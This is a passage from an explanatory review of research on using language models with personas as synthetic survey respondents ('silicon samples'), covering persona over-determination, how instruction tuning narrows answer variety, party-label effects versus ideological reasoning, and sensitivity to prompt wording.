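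The persona explains 73 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only roughly 30 percent of the variance (the squared correlation, 0.55²) follows the average answers of real people with the same attributes. More than half of the persona's effect is therefore unrelated to the effect those attributes have among real people. For Gemini, the share is about half. The models follow the persona too closely and also get part of what it implies wrong.

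The correlation with the answers of the particular person behind each persona was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The fair benchmark is 0.44, which the regression achieved using the same 31 attributes, rather than 1. If a model has no information about a person beyond the profile, its correlation with that person's answers should roughly equal its correlation with the conditional mean multiplied by the correlation between the conditional mean and the person's answers. That gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. These are close to the actual results, so the low figures need little further explanation.

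### Asking again, and leaving attributes out

Asking the same persona several times restored little of the missing disagreement when Suchecki and Florès tested 1,000 personas on GPT-5-mini in three runs. Two runs gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, which is 12 percent of the 0.808 that the profile leaves unexplained among real people.

The ten Polish women from the first section show how little this is. They rated their worry about climate change from 1 to 5, and their answers were 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. With about 12 percent of that variance, the answers could be eight 3s, one 2 and one 4. Random variation between runs is also the wrong kind of variation. A real woman who is unusually worried about the climate will probably still be worried next month, and her worry may affect how she votes. An unusual answer from one run of the model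 has no such connection to the next run or the next question.

In another experiment, the researchers withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. For the question about personal responsibility for climate change, these were caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people. In one version they deleted these lines from the persona, and in another they kept the labels but replaced the values with "not recorded".

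| | All 31 attributes | Three lines deleted | Three values "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Variance that the persona explains (AEV) | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Share of answers in the most common category | 45% | 55% | 55% |

The persona-driven variation fell by about half, which confirms that these attributes influence the answers and do not merely correlate with them. The two versions gave similar results, so the shorter prompt was not the main reason for the drop.

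The total variance is more revealing. When a researcher knows less about real people, their answers still vary as much as before. The explained part of the variance shrinks, and the unexplained part grows by the same amount. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the explained part shrank by almost 0.2 when the lines were missing, but the unexplained part rose only from 0.186 to 0.198. The total variance fell because more personas got the same answer, and nothing in the output showed that the model had less information.

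The remaining 28 attributes partly made up for the three that were deleted. They could account for an AEV of 0.184 when the model saw the full persona and 0.230 after the deletion. The increase replaced 19 percent of what the three missing attributes had contributed, or 14 percent in the "not recorded" version. In an earlier test that removed only the top-ranked attribute, the second-ranked attribute became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

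The results varied widely between questions. On life satisfaction, only about a tenth of the persona-driven variation remained. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, that variation rose by about a quarter, and openness to new experiences became the leading attribute.

### Objections to the result

The most obvious objection is that human answers are noisy. People misread questions, click carelessly and change their minds, and no profile can predict that. Suchecki and Florès therefore corrected R² for reliability, the share of the variance in the answers that is not noise. If 30 percent of the variance is noise, the reliability is 0.7 and the human R² rises from 0.192 to 0.27 (0.192 / 0.7). Correcting for the variation between GPT-5-mini's runs raises its R² to 0.88. Even if half of the human variance were noise, the human R² would be only 0.38. It would match the model's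 on a typical question only if the reliability were about 0.22, with noise making up 78 percent of the variance in people's answers. The researchers assumed these reliabilities rather than measuring them, but a value that low is hard to believe for questions about religion or life satisfaction.

Random noise in the answers explains the AEV results even less well. Noise adds to the variance that the persona does not explain and leaves the explained variance about the same, so it cannot account for a persona effect two or three times too large.

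A better objection, which the reliability analysis does not cover, is that the persona itself may contain errors. Suppose a participant carelessly said that equal treatment mattered a great deal to her. Her other answers will not reflect that rating, but the model will answer as if it were accurate. Such errors weaken the link between values and opinions among real people but not in the model. They could also explain part of the difference in weights, since a survey always records a person's country correctly but may record her values less well. Still, buyers of silicon samples get answers based on such ratings, so a good simulation would have to allow for the errors in them.

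The prompt may also have contributed. The country always came first and the 21 values always came last, just before the question, which may have given the values extra influence. The instruction described the model as "role-playing as a consumer", an odd frame for questions about immigration and political trust. All the prompts were in English, whatever the persona's country. Suchecki and Florès did not vary any of this, so the exact weights may not hold for other prompts.

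A smaller worry is that Gemini ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most random variation. But GPT-5-mini ran at a temperature of 1, and its R² was even higher.

Neither model was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the GPT-5-mini version dated from August 2025. A stronger model might estimate each group's average answer better, but that alone would not restore the disagreement within the group, and the larger models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested moved further towards typical respondents. The general result does not rest on one prompt and two models, because Bang and colleagues also found that party explained several times as much of the variation in simulated answers as it should have. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but the paper only partly favours such a company's interests. The paper supports using synthetic samples to compare broad segments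 of a population and rejects them as stand-ins for individuals.

### Training text and instruction tuning

Suchecki and Florès looked only at answers, so their study cannot show what causes over-determination. The training text may be one cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that much of the text that names an identity is written about the group rather than by its members. Such text probably focuses on what makes the group distinctive, so a model trained on it could learn too strong a link between identities and opinions. Wang and colleagues showed that models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models on different text.

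The training text cannot be the whole explanation, because models that share most of it behave very differently. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 economic questions that Pew asked Americans in 2019. The models answered in their own words as members of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes and Protestants. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's four answer options.

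The researchers measured how far apart each pair of groups' answers were using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages. If one group splits 70–30 and another 40–60, the distance is half of 30 + 30, or 30 points. The table shows the average ratio of simulated to real distance, so 1 would be correct.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
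|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models made the groups too similar, and the tuned models made them about twice as different as they really are. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups were furthest apart. This is the most direct evidence that training after the base stage causes exaggeration.

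The comparison between base and tuned models has limits. The two kinds of model need different prompts, so the base models got an interview transcript to continue and the tuned models got an instruction. The questions were all about economics, where parties differ a lot. Nobody knows whether the largest commercial models follow the same pattern, because their developers do not release the base versions.

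Grief-Albert and colleagues hypothesize that tuning gives a model one fixed character, a helpful assistant, which then plays the respondent. Every simulated Republican would be the same assistant's idea of a Republican. They also mention a simpler alternative, that tuning just makes the output less random.

An earlier study found more mixed effects from tuning. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared unaligned versions of six open models with aligned ones, meaning versions with instruction tuning and further training on human preferences. The team included Argyle and Busby, who had introduced silicon sampling with a base model.

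In the first of two experiments, the models had to continue a statement such as "I am a Republican. I dislike Democrats." with an opinion about the other group. When given the same unfinished sentence, the aligned models added moral commentary in about 40 percent of their replies and the base models in 1 percent. Even when instructed not to answer as an AI assistant, the aligned models did so nearly a quarter of the time. A third of the prompts expressed dislike of the other group, and about a third of the base models' replies included something negative about it. Only 9 percent of the aligned models' replies did under those instructions.

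The second experiment repeated the task in which Americans had described each party in four words. The aligned models chose more positive and less extreme words than the base models did. Their words also made the writer's party easier to guess, and on this measure all but one of the aligned models came closer to the human lists than their base versions did. A stronger link between persona and text can therefore be an improvement where the base model's link is too weak. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is better for every task. Their study supports the claim that tuning removes some opinions people hold, but it does not directly test over-determination because they did not measure how much of the variation the persona explains.

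### Models that can describe a distribution but not draw from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives the clearest account of how tuning reduces variety. In 200 separate calls, the researchers told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction was affecting its answers. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

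Raising the temperature does not solve this. The software divides the gap between two possible answers' scores by the temperature, and the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer are e to the power of the result. On some of the tasks, the gap was more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17.

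The same thing happened with personas. The researchers asked GPT-4o each Pew survey question 50 times per persona, and for 57 percent of the persona-question pairs it gave the same answer every time.

This collapse could produce over-determination in the same way that always choosing the likelier answer did in the bypass example. A model that has learned the true percentages could still produce a sample in which housing determines every answer.

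The researchers also have good evidence that tuning makes the collapse worse. They gave base and tuned versions of three small models a set of target distributions and measured how far the actual answers were from them, again using total variation distance. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo 2, whose developers have released a version from every stage of training, the error grew at each step:

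| Stage of training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After training with rewards for verifiably correct answers | 0.442 |

Further pretraining did not have this effect. A version of Qwen trained on a lot of extra text, mostly code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original base model's. The researchers also scaled the changes that tuning had made to a model's parameters down and up, and the error increased with the size of the change. This is close to an experimental test of whether tuning causes the error, although it used invented distributions rather than survey personas.

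Base models are not reliable either, since all three failed on the targets with five unequal options. The collapse also cannot explain everything that Suchecki and Florès found. GPT-5-mini gave different answers in about 30 percent of repeated pairs, so it had not collapsed completely. Always giving the most likely answer also would not by itself make a model rely on values where real people's answers depend more on their country.

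### Rewards for the likeliest answer

Why would tuning have this effect? Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose an accuracy-optimisation hypothesis: a system trained to match people's answers as often as possible will learn to give the most common one. Suppose a share p of a group says yes, and the model says yes with probability q. The chance that the model matches a random member of the group is

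qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Raising q changes the chance of a match by 2p − 1 times the increase, which is positive whenever p is above one half. The chance is therefore highest at q = 1, which is why the likelier-answer rule matched more homeowners in the bypass example than random draws did. With more than two options, always giving the most common answer still gives the most matches on average, because the chance of a match is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over the options, which can't exceed that answer's share.

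Li and colleagues compared this strategy with the answers of GPT-4 and three Llama models from 2024. They built 395 personas from sex, race, education and religion, and asked about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. The table shows the chance that an answer matches that of a real member of the group, weighted to represent the American population.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 56% | 59% |
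| Random draws at the group's true rates | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 55% |

GPT-4 did better than drawing answers at random at the true rates, which it could do only by favouring common answers more than real people do. It did worse than the ideal strategy, partly because it was sometimes wrong about which answer was most common. These results fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that training for accuracy caused the behaviour.

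The hypothesis also does not apply to all training. Developers train base models to maximise log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. For the homeowners, the average score would be 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. At q = 0.7 the score is −0.61, and at q = 0.99 it falls to −1.39, because the model scores very low whenever someone says no. Base training therefore rewards a model for getting the percentages right. Later training often rewards the single best answer, and a model then does best by repeating that answer.

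This explanation fits the pattern in the base and tuned models, but it cannot be the only cause. The tuned Mistral model learned from example answers and, according to its developers' public description, had no later stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its error more than doubled. One possible reason is that the examples mostly show one good reply to each request, so they contain little disagreement. Researchers could test the effect of rewards directly by training the same model with different rewards and comparing the spread of its answers.

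### Does naming an attribute make it matter?

Merely mentioning a trait in the persona may also influence the model's answer. If a prompt says that a person is Catholic and then asks about abortion, the model may treat the religion as a hint about the expected answer. Catholics in a real survey may be asked the same question without any mention of their religion, and many of them do not think of it when they answer.

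One result from Li and colleagues fits this idea. They gave GPT-4 and the largest Llama model personas that specified sex, race and education. The models' most common answer to the abortion question was that a woman should always be able to choose, and about half of the real respondents agreed. When the researchers added religion to the personas, the most common answer across the whole sample became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life, which 23 percent of real respondents chose. Adding religion only divides the same population into smaller groups, so the sample's overall answers should have stayed the same.

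But religion is also informative about abortion, and the models may simply have had a wrong idea of what most American Christians think. On immigration, adding attributes changed the totals much less. The masking experiment counts against the simplest version of the idea, because leaving an attribute's label in the persona without its value had almost the same effect as deleting the line. It did not test whether mentioning a value gives it too much weight. A better test would add facts unrelated to real people's answers to a question, such as a favourite colour, and check whether the model's answers depend on them. No one has yet done this for survey personas, so the claim that mentioning an attribute makes it matter is still a conjecture.

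## Party labels or ideological reasoning?

Many critics of silicon samples argue that a model playing a Republican gives whatever answer usually goes with the word "Republican", and that the rest of the persona's outlook hardly affects the answer. If so, a sample could have the right percentages and still reveal nothing about how people with a particular outlook see an issue.

Suppose a model is given the persona of a Republican who grows soybeans in Iowa and sells most of them to China, and is asked whether he supports tariffs on Chinese goods. The model could answer yes because most Republicans do. But China might respond by taxing American soybeans, so he has a good reason to say no.

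### What counts as a grounded answer

An answer is grounded in a person's outlook if it follows from their other beliefs and values and changes when those change. The same reasoning must also work for people who disagree with their group and for new issues.

The farmer's "no" follows from his belief that his farm depends on foreign buyers. If the persona instead described another Republican, who raises pigs for local butchers and blames imports for his losses, the answer should become "yes". The soybean farmer's answer should stay "no" even if nearly every other Republican supports tariffs. If Congress proposed a new fee on foreign cargo ships, a model should be able to predict that he would dislike that too, before any pollster had asked about it.

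These conditions concern a model's answers and don't require it to think as people do, so researchers can test them by changing the persona or the question.

A model can also get answers right without working from people's beliefs. If its training text includes a poll showing that 70 percent of Republicans support the tariffs, it can recall that figure without any information about their reasons. Recall works only for questions that someone has already asked. A model can also rely on the party label and give the position the party is known for. This works for new questions if the party has a predictable side, but it gives the wrong answer for the soybean farmer. For most Republicans, recall, the party label and their actual beliefs all lead to the same answer, so an accurate overall percentage doesn't show which one produced it.

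### The critics' argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A persona's party affects simulated answers more than it affects real people's answers.
2. It does so because the model links the party's name to typical positions, while the person's other beliefs play little part.
3. Answers produced in this way will be wrong for people who disagree with their party, and unreliable on issues where the party has no known position.
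4. Silicon samples therefore add little to a table of past survey results by party.

There is strong evidence that party has the larger effect. But the size of the effect does not show what causes it, and the conclusion does not hold if models also make good use of people's other beliefs.

### How much the answers depend on party

Shor and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. Their paper is a working draft from January 2026 with several sections still blank, including the conclusions, so its results could change. They had models play participants in a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans and answer 30 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration. The tables cover about 30 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to commercial ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini.

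Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, did best, matching 72 percent of individual answers. Its proportionate reduction in error was 0.35, which implies that guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right about 57 percent of the time. The model's answers clearly contained some information about who believes what, but a rule that used only party might do as well. If 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans took their own party's side on a typical question, predicting that everyone sides with their party would also be right 72 percent of the time. Comparing the models with such a rule would show how much the rest of the profile improves their accuracy.

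The models could also have been reproducing published results from the survey, if their training data included them. Shor and colleagues chose the 2021 survey because they were reasonably certain that every model's training data extended that far.

To measure the influence of party, the researchers used regression to predict the real answers from people's characteristics, did the same for the simulated answers, and compared the weights. The simulated answers depended heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. They also combined each person's answers into an ideal point, a position on a left-right scale. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones for 26 of the 27 models listed.

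The problem seems to persist in newer models. Bang and colleagues found the largest party effect, 7.6 times the human one, in GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that they tested in October 2026. The effects in the two open models ranged from 2.5 to 4.3 times the human one. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more uniform.

Defenders of the method can reply that party is also the best single predictor of many political opinions among real voters, so a simulation that ignored it would be wrong. The early vote predictions became much less accurate when researchers removed party and ideology from the personas. Using party is therefore not always stereotyping, but that does not justify a party effect several times too large.

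Whether the models' errors are larger for Republicans or Democrats depends on the measure. When Shor and colleagues compared levels of support for each policy, every model had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude 3 Haiku's median error was 12 points for Democrats and 24 for Republicans. But when they compared ideal points, 18 of the 27 models were further off for Democrats. One possible reason is that errors in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out in a single score.

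*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), by contrast, found that models estimated the average opinion of whole ideological groups best for moderates and less accurately towards both ends of the spectrum. A clear political label therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

### Black Republicans and other small groups

If models rely on party labels, they should do badly for groups whose members often differ from the rest of their party. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The draft's detailed results for such groups come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and only partly support this conclusion.

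| Group | People in the survey | Average error | Questions with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 17 points | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 19 points | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 50% |

The average error is slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white Republicans, so by this measure the model has trouble with Republicans in general. But the simulated Black Republicans took the correct side on only 15 of the 30 questions, no better than chance, compared with 25 for white Republicans.

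The two measures can disagree because whether a model gets the majority position right depends on how evenly the group divides. If 80 percent of a group supports a policy and the model says 55 percent, its error is 25 points but it gets the majority position right. If 52 percent support it and the model says 45, the error is 7 points but the model gets the majority position wrong. Black Republicans may simply be more divided on these questions than white Republicans are.

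The survey included only 121 people in this group, which gives its own figures a margin of error of up to 9 points, so some of the model's apparent error may come from the survey. The results are still a good reason not to use this model to find out which side Black Republicans take, though they do not show that accuracy always falls as groups get smaller.

Whole-sample results can hide larger errors within political groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 10 points for the whole sample, but 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans.

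### What regression weights cannot show

A large regression weight on party does not show how a model arrived at its answer. Two models could both oppose a new environmental regulation whenever they play a Republican. One might have a stored link between Republicans and that position, while the other combines two more general facts, that Republicans tend to distrust regulation and that this policy would increase it. The regression weights would be identical because the models would give the same answers.

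The personas in these studies make the two cases especially hard to tell apart. If a profile gives only party, ideology and a few demographic facts, a model has no other beliefs to work from, and a human expert would also have to rely heavily on party. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues note in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* that researchers lack a deeper understanding of how "opinion formation" works inside a model. They study this by examining how models link personas to German parties.

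This objection weakens the criticism, because showing that party labels replace reasoning requires evidence beyond the weights. The claim that party has a special role is even weaker, because Suchecki and Florès found that models lean heavily on values instead when personas include them. The general fault may be giving too much weight to whichever detail seems closest to the question.

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the label and change the beliefs, or that supply a person's beliefs and ask about something else.

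### Personas who break with their group

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) gave models personas that combined a group with an opinion. It used Pew survey data to decide which opinions were more or less common in each group. Some combinations were expected, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and others were unexpected, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending.

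Seven models were then asked to write statements that the persona would agree with and others would dispute. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's stated opinion or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched human raters' judgments. The table shows the average share of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

| Topic | Opinion without a group | Expected combination | Unexpected combination |
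|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The prompt stated the opinion, so the models did not have to infer it. Yet adding an unexpected political label reduced the share of correct statements by about 16 percentage points, while adding an expected one made almost no difference. An unexpected label can therefore lead a model away from a belief the prompt gives the persona.

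But the models' answers depended on both the political label and the opinion, and when the two conflicted, the models usually followed the opinion. A model that followed only the label would have scored close to zero on the unexpected combinations, whereas these models averaged 76 percent.

Such combinations are common. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A model that simulates them poorly will misrepresent a large part of the public.

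The study has two main weaknesses. A liberal who supports military spending might defend it cautiously, and the judge could mistake that realistic statement for opposition. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the gap may have narrowed. On the other hand, the models only had to write in support of a given opinion, which is much easier than inferring an opinion that the persona doesn't mention.

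### Predicting opinions from other opinions

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) set this harder task in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each person, the models received five background facts, including party, and the answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall percentages for those 14 questions, which showed which answers were common.

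| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on the five background facts | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 52.1% |
| Random forest on background facts and 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, was trained on the full answers of about 960 other people in the survey, while the language models had no such examples. Qwen's proportionate reduction in error, which measures improvement over guessing the most common answer, was 0.10, a little under half the random forest's 0.22.

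These results count against the strongest version of the criticism. The regression included party but hardly did better than guessing, so Qwen's extra five points probably came largely from the person's other opinions. At least some models can use beliefs as well as party labels, although the beliefs helped Gemma very little.

But most of this may be short-range inference, because every question the models had to predict was closely related to at least one of the 28 answers they were given. For example, they predicted trust in the executive from information that included trust in other institutions. A person who trusts one institution often trusts another, so a model can predict this without inferring much about the person's wider outlook.

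Ku and colleagues found that the models did best on topics the researchers consider closely tied to party. On average, the models matched 67 percent of answers about which party would do most for welfare, but only 23 percent on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The ranking is less informative because the questions had different numbers of options. For example, how much someone likes the ruling party is a highly partisan opinion, but the models matched only 30 percent of those answers, which were on a scale from 0 to 10.

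The independence question is more revealing because the random forest matched 56 percent of answers on the same 11-point scale. The models were given each person's national identity and views on the pace of independence and unification, but failed to turn this relevant information into the right number. Part of the random forest's advantage may come from learning how people in Taiwan use this scale.

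Other studies disagree about whether adding more of a person's opinions to a persona helps. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* describes a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which the three past opinions most similar to the question worked as well as a profile containing demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. *Necessary for What?* cites work in which digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins built from demographics alone. These results are compatible if models use a belief mainly when its wording or subject is close to the question. Models would then meet the first condition for a grounded answer only on questions that resemble one already in the persona.

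There is less evidence on entirely new issues. Morris and colleagues found their largest error on a question about how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, but that question measures attention to the news more than political outlook. A proper test would ask about a proposal that appeared after the model's training ended, and check whether the model answers differently for people who share a party but hold different beliefs.

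### Whether the answers fit together

Another way to detect an outlook is to examine how a person's answers relate to each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this outside politics. They had 37 models answer a 2020 survey using the profiles of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had taken it. Its 68 questions covered attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance.

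The models probably did not produce these results by recalling the survey data. They could reproduce at most 4.7 percent of the survey's questions word for word, and those that reproduced more did not score better. This does not show whether the models had memorised the answers, but that is unlikely because the data came from a Lithuanian master's thesis.

The models responded sensibly when the researchers changed only one fact in a profile. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the difference of 0.46 among real people. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among real people, and changing gender moved them by only 0.06. In this survey, naming a person's role did not produce a caricature. The strong effect of party may be partly specific to politics, where training text often presents the two sides as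 opposites.

The relations between answers were less convincing. The researchers combined six kinds of similarity to human data, such as similar correlations and group differences, into one score. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a Gaussian copula (0.82), the statistical method from the earlier coverage tests. The copula was fitted to other employees' answers and used no language model. Real answers from the same 100 people scored 0.89.

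The models also produced relationships that were absent from the human data. The survey was designed to study whether attitudes to change affect performance indirectly, by making employees more or less engaged. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects of this kind that did not appear in the human data, and four of them appeared in the synthetic data. A researcher who relied on the synthetic data could have wrongly published those four as findings about employees.

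A regression trained on synthetic respondents also predicted real people's answers poorly. Its average R² was −0.14, meaning it was less accurate than predicting the average answer for everyone. When trained on real people, the regression had an R² of 0.28 in predicting the answers of other real people.

### Are real people any more ideological?

The critics' standard assumes that people's opinions come from a coherent outlook. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that most people's do not. His central concept was ideological constraint, which is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. For example, if everyone who wants lower taxes also opposes gun control, the two opinions are tightly constrained.

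Converse found little constraint in most citizens and more among people who follow politics closely. According to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, he concluded that voters tend not to understand ideology clearly or hold consistent opinions across issues or over time. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites foundational studies that found fewer than 20 percent of voters hold ideologically consistent views.

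Even politically active people may fail part of the test. Coppock and Green (2022) distinguish static constraint, where people's opinions fit together at one moment, from dynamic constraint, where changing one opinion leads to changes in related ones. A sample of political elites showed static but not dynamic constraint. One experiment suggested that this may be because elites are more likely to be criticised for taking inconsistent positions.

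This objection seriously weakens the usual form of the criticism. If most people don't derive their opinions from an ideology, a faithful simulation of them shouldn't either. A model that derived the soybean farmer's view of shipping fees from his view of tariffs might make him more logical than he is.

Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, finds that Americans' belief systems have changed dramatically since 2000, with more people thinking in terms of ideological concepts or policy. The objection may therefore be somewhat weaker for Americans today than when Converse wrote in 1964, but current surveys still show much less constraint than silicon samples do.

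Bang and colleagues measured this by correlating opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans. Across three American surveys, the correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the silicon samples as among real people. The researchers write that the simulated public behaves like "a population of ideologues". *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reports a similar result with 28 models and 52 questions from a 2024 survey.

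One of Barrie and Cerina's measures was the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, such as left to right. If every pair of n questions correlates at r, this share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If every pair of the 52 questions had the same correlation r, the main dimension would account for about 12 percent of the variation in answers when r is 0.1 and 31 percent when r is 0.3. The models' answers had too much of their variation on this dimension and missed smaller patterns found among real people, such as opinions that go together for reasons unrelated to left and right.

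A party label alone can produce such tidy opinions, even though they look like the result of strong ideological reasoning. If party is the only thing that connects two opinions, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with party. When party explains 10 percent of the variation in each opinion, each correlates with party at √0.10, so the two opinions correlate at 0.10. When party explains 40 percent, they correlate at 0.40. A model that exaggerates the effect of party on each issue therefore makes unrelated issues look connected.

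Barrie and Cerina's other main result fits this explanation. When they controlled for the traits listed in the persona, the links between opinions weakened far more in the models' answers than in people's. This would happen if the models' consistency came mostly from the label. It would also happen if a model reasoned perfectly from the same short profile, at least when each question is a separate call, because the answers would have only that profile in common. Either way, the result shows that the personas lack the other sources of consistency that real people have.

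Bang and colleagues also generated answers without a language model, drawing each one at random according to the real percentages for the person's party. Opinions on unrelated subjects were then only about half as strongly correlated as among real people. Party therefore explains only part of the correlation between people's opinions, and a simulated sample that matched the real party effect would still need other sources for the rest.

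Noise in the human answers could explain some of the difference between models and people. If two questions have the same reliability, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. A reliability of about 0.63 would explain the smallest excess that Bang and colleagues found, 1.6 times. The largest excess would require a reliability of about 0.22, which is implausible for most political questions.

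People whose opinions on different issues are only weakly related are not necessarily answering at random. Converse's critics argued that opinions seemed unstable in large part because the survey questions were imperfect, and in Bang and colleagues' data, weaker partisans' answers were as stable as other people's. Real people have lasting opinions that neither their party nor any obvious principle predicts. Silicon samples tend to replace these with the party's position, which is a better criticism of them than their lack of ideology.

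Models do not always simulate ideologically consistent voters. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to answer as an American voter of unspecified party, and compared their answers with those of real voters in eight issue areas. Many models took strongly liberal positions on some issues and strongly conservative ones on others, and most were about as inconsistent as the median voter. The study used a different measure from Bang and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, it suggests that much of the excess consistency appears only when the prompt assigns the voter a side.

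## Why small changes to the prompt change the answers

Prompt changes that leave the persona the same, such as moving the word "Republican" from the start of the description to the end, can shift a silicon sample's results by more than a poll's margin of error. A model's answers should depend on facts about the voter, such as party, and not on the order in which the prompt lists them.

### What counts as brittleness

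A silicon sample is brittle if its answers change with details of the procedure that should not matter, such as the order of the attributes, the layout of the persona or the order of the answer options. The masking test, which withheld three attributes from GPT-5-mini, did not measure brittleness, because having less information about a person should change a prediction.

A model may give different answers to the same prompt on two runs, and this random variation can look like brittleness. A test therefore needs repeat runs of the same prompt for comparison. Real people also react to the wording and order of questions, so a faithful simulation should react in the same way.

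*When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026, tested the stability of answers from two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran the same prompt twice, then reversed the order of the answer options, and separately rewrote the persona's list of facts as a sentence. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
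| General Social Survey, same prompt again | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| General Social Survey, options reversed | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| General Social Survey, persona as a sentence | about 9% | about 9% |
| World Values Survey, options reversed | 22.6% | 14.3% |

On the American questions, each change altered several times as many answers as a repeat run did. The World Values Survey figures have no repeat run for comparison, and many of the survey's questions use a ten-point scale, which gives an answer more ways to change.

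The percentages for the whole sample can move by much less than the share of answers that change. Suppose 98 of 1,000 answers to a yes-or-no question change, 60 from yes to no and 38 from no to yes. Support falls by only 2.2 points. It would fall by 9.8 points if all 98 changed from yes to no.

### Changes that affect people and changes that do not

Survey researchers have studied for decades how the wording and format of questions affect people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with statements they are shown, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. They also respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", although the two mean the same thing.

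Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models share five biases that people show when answering surveys. They took questions from Pew surveys and wrote a second version of each that should shift people's answers in a known direction. They also made versions with typing errors or scrambled letters, which earlier research suggested would not affect people's answers. Nine models answered each version 50 times, across 2,578 pairs of questions.

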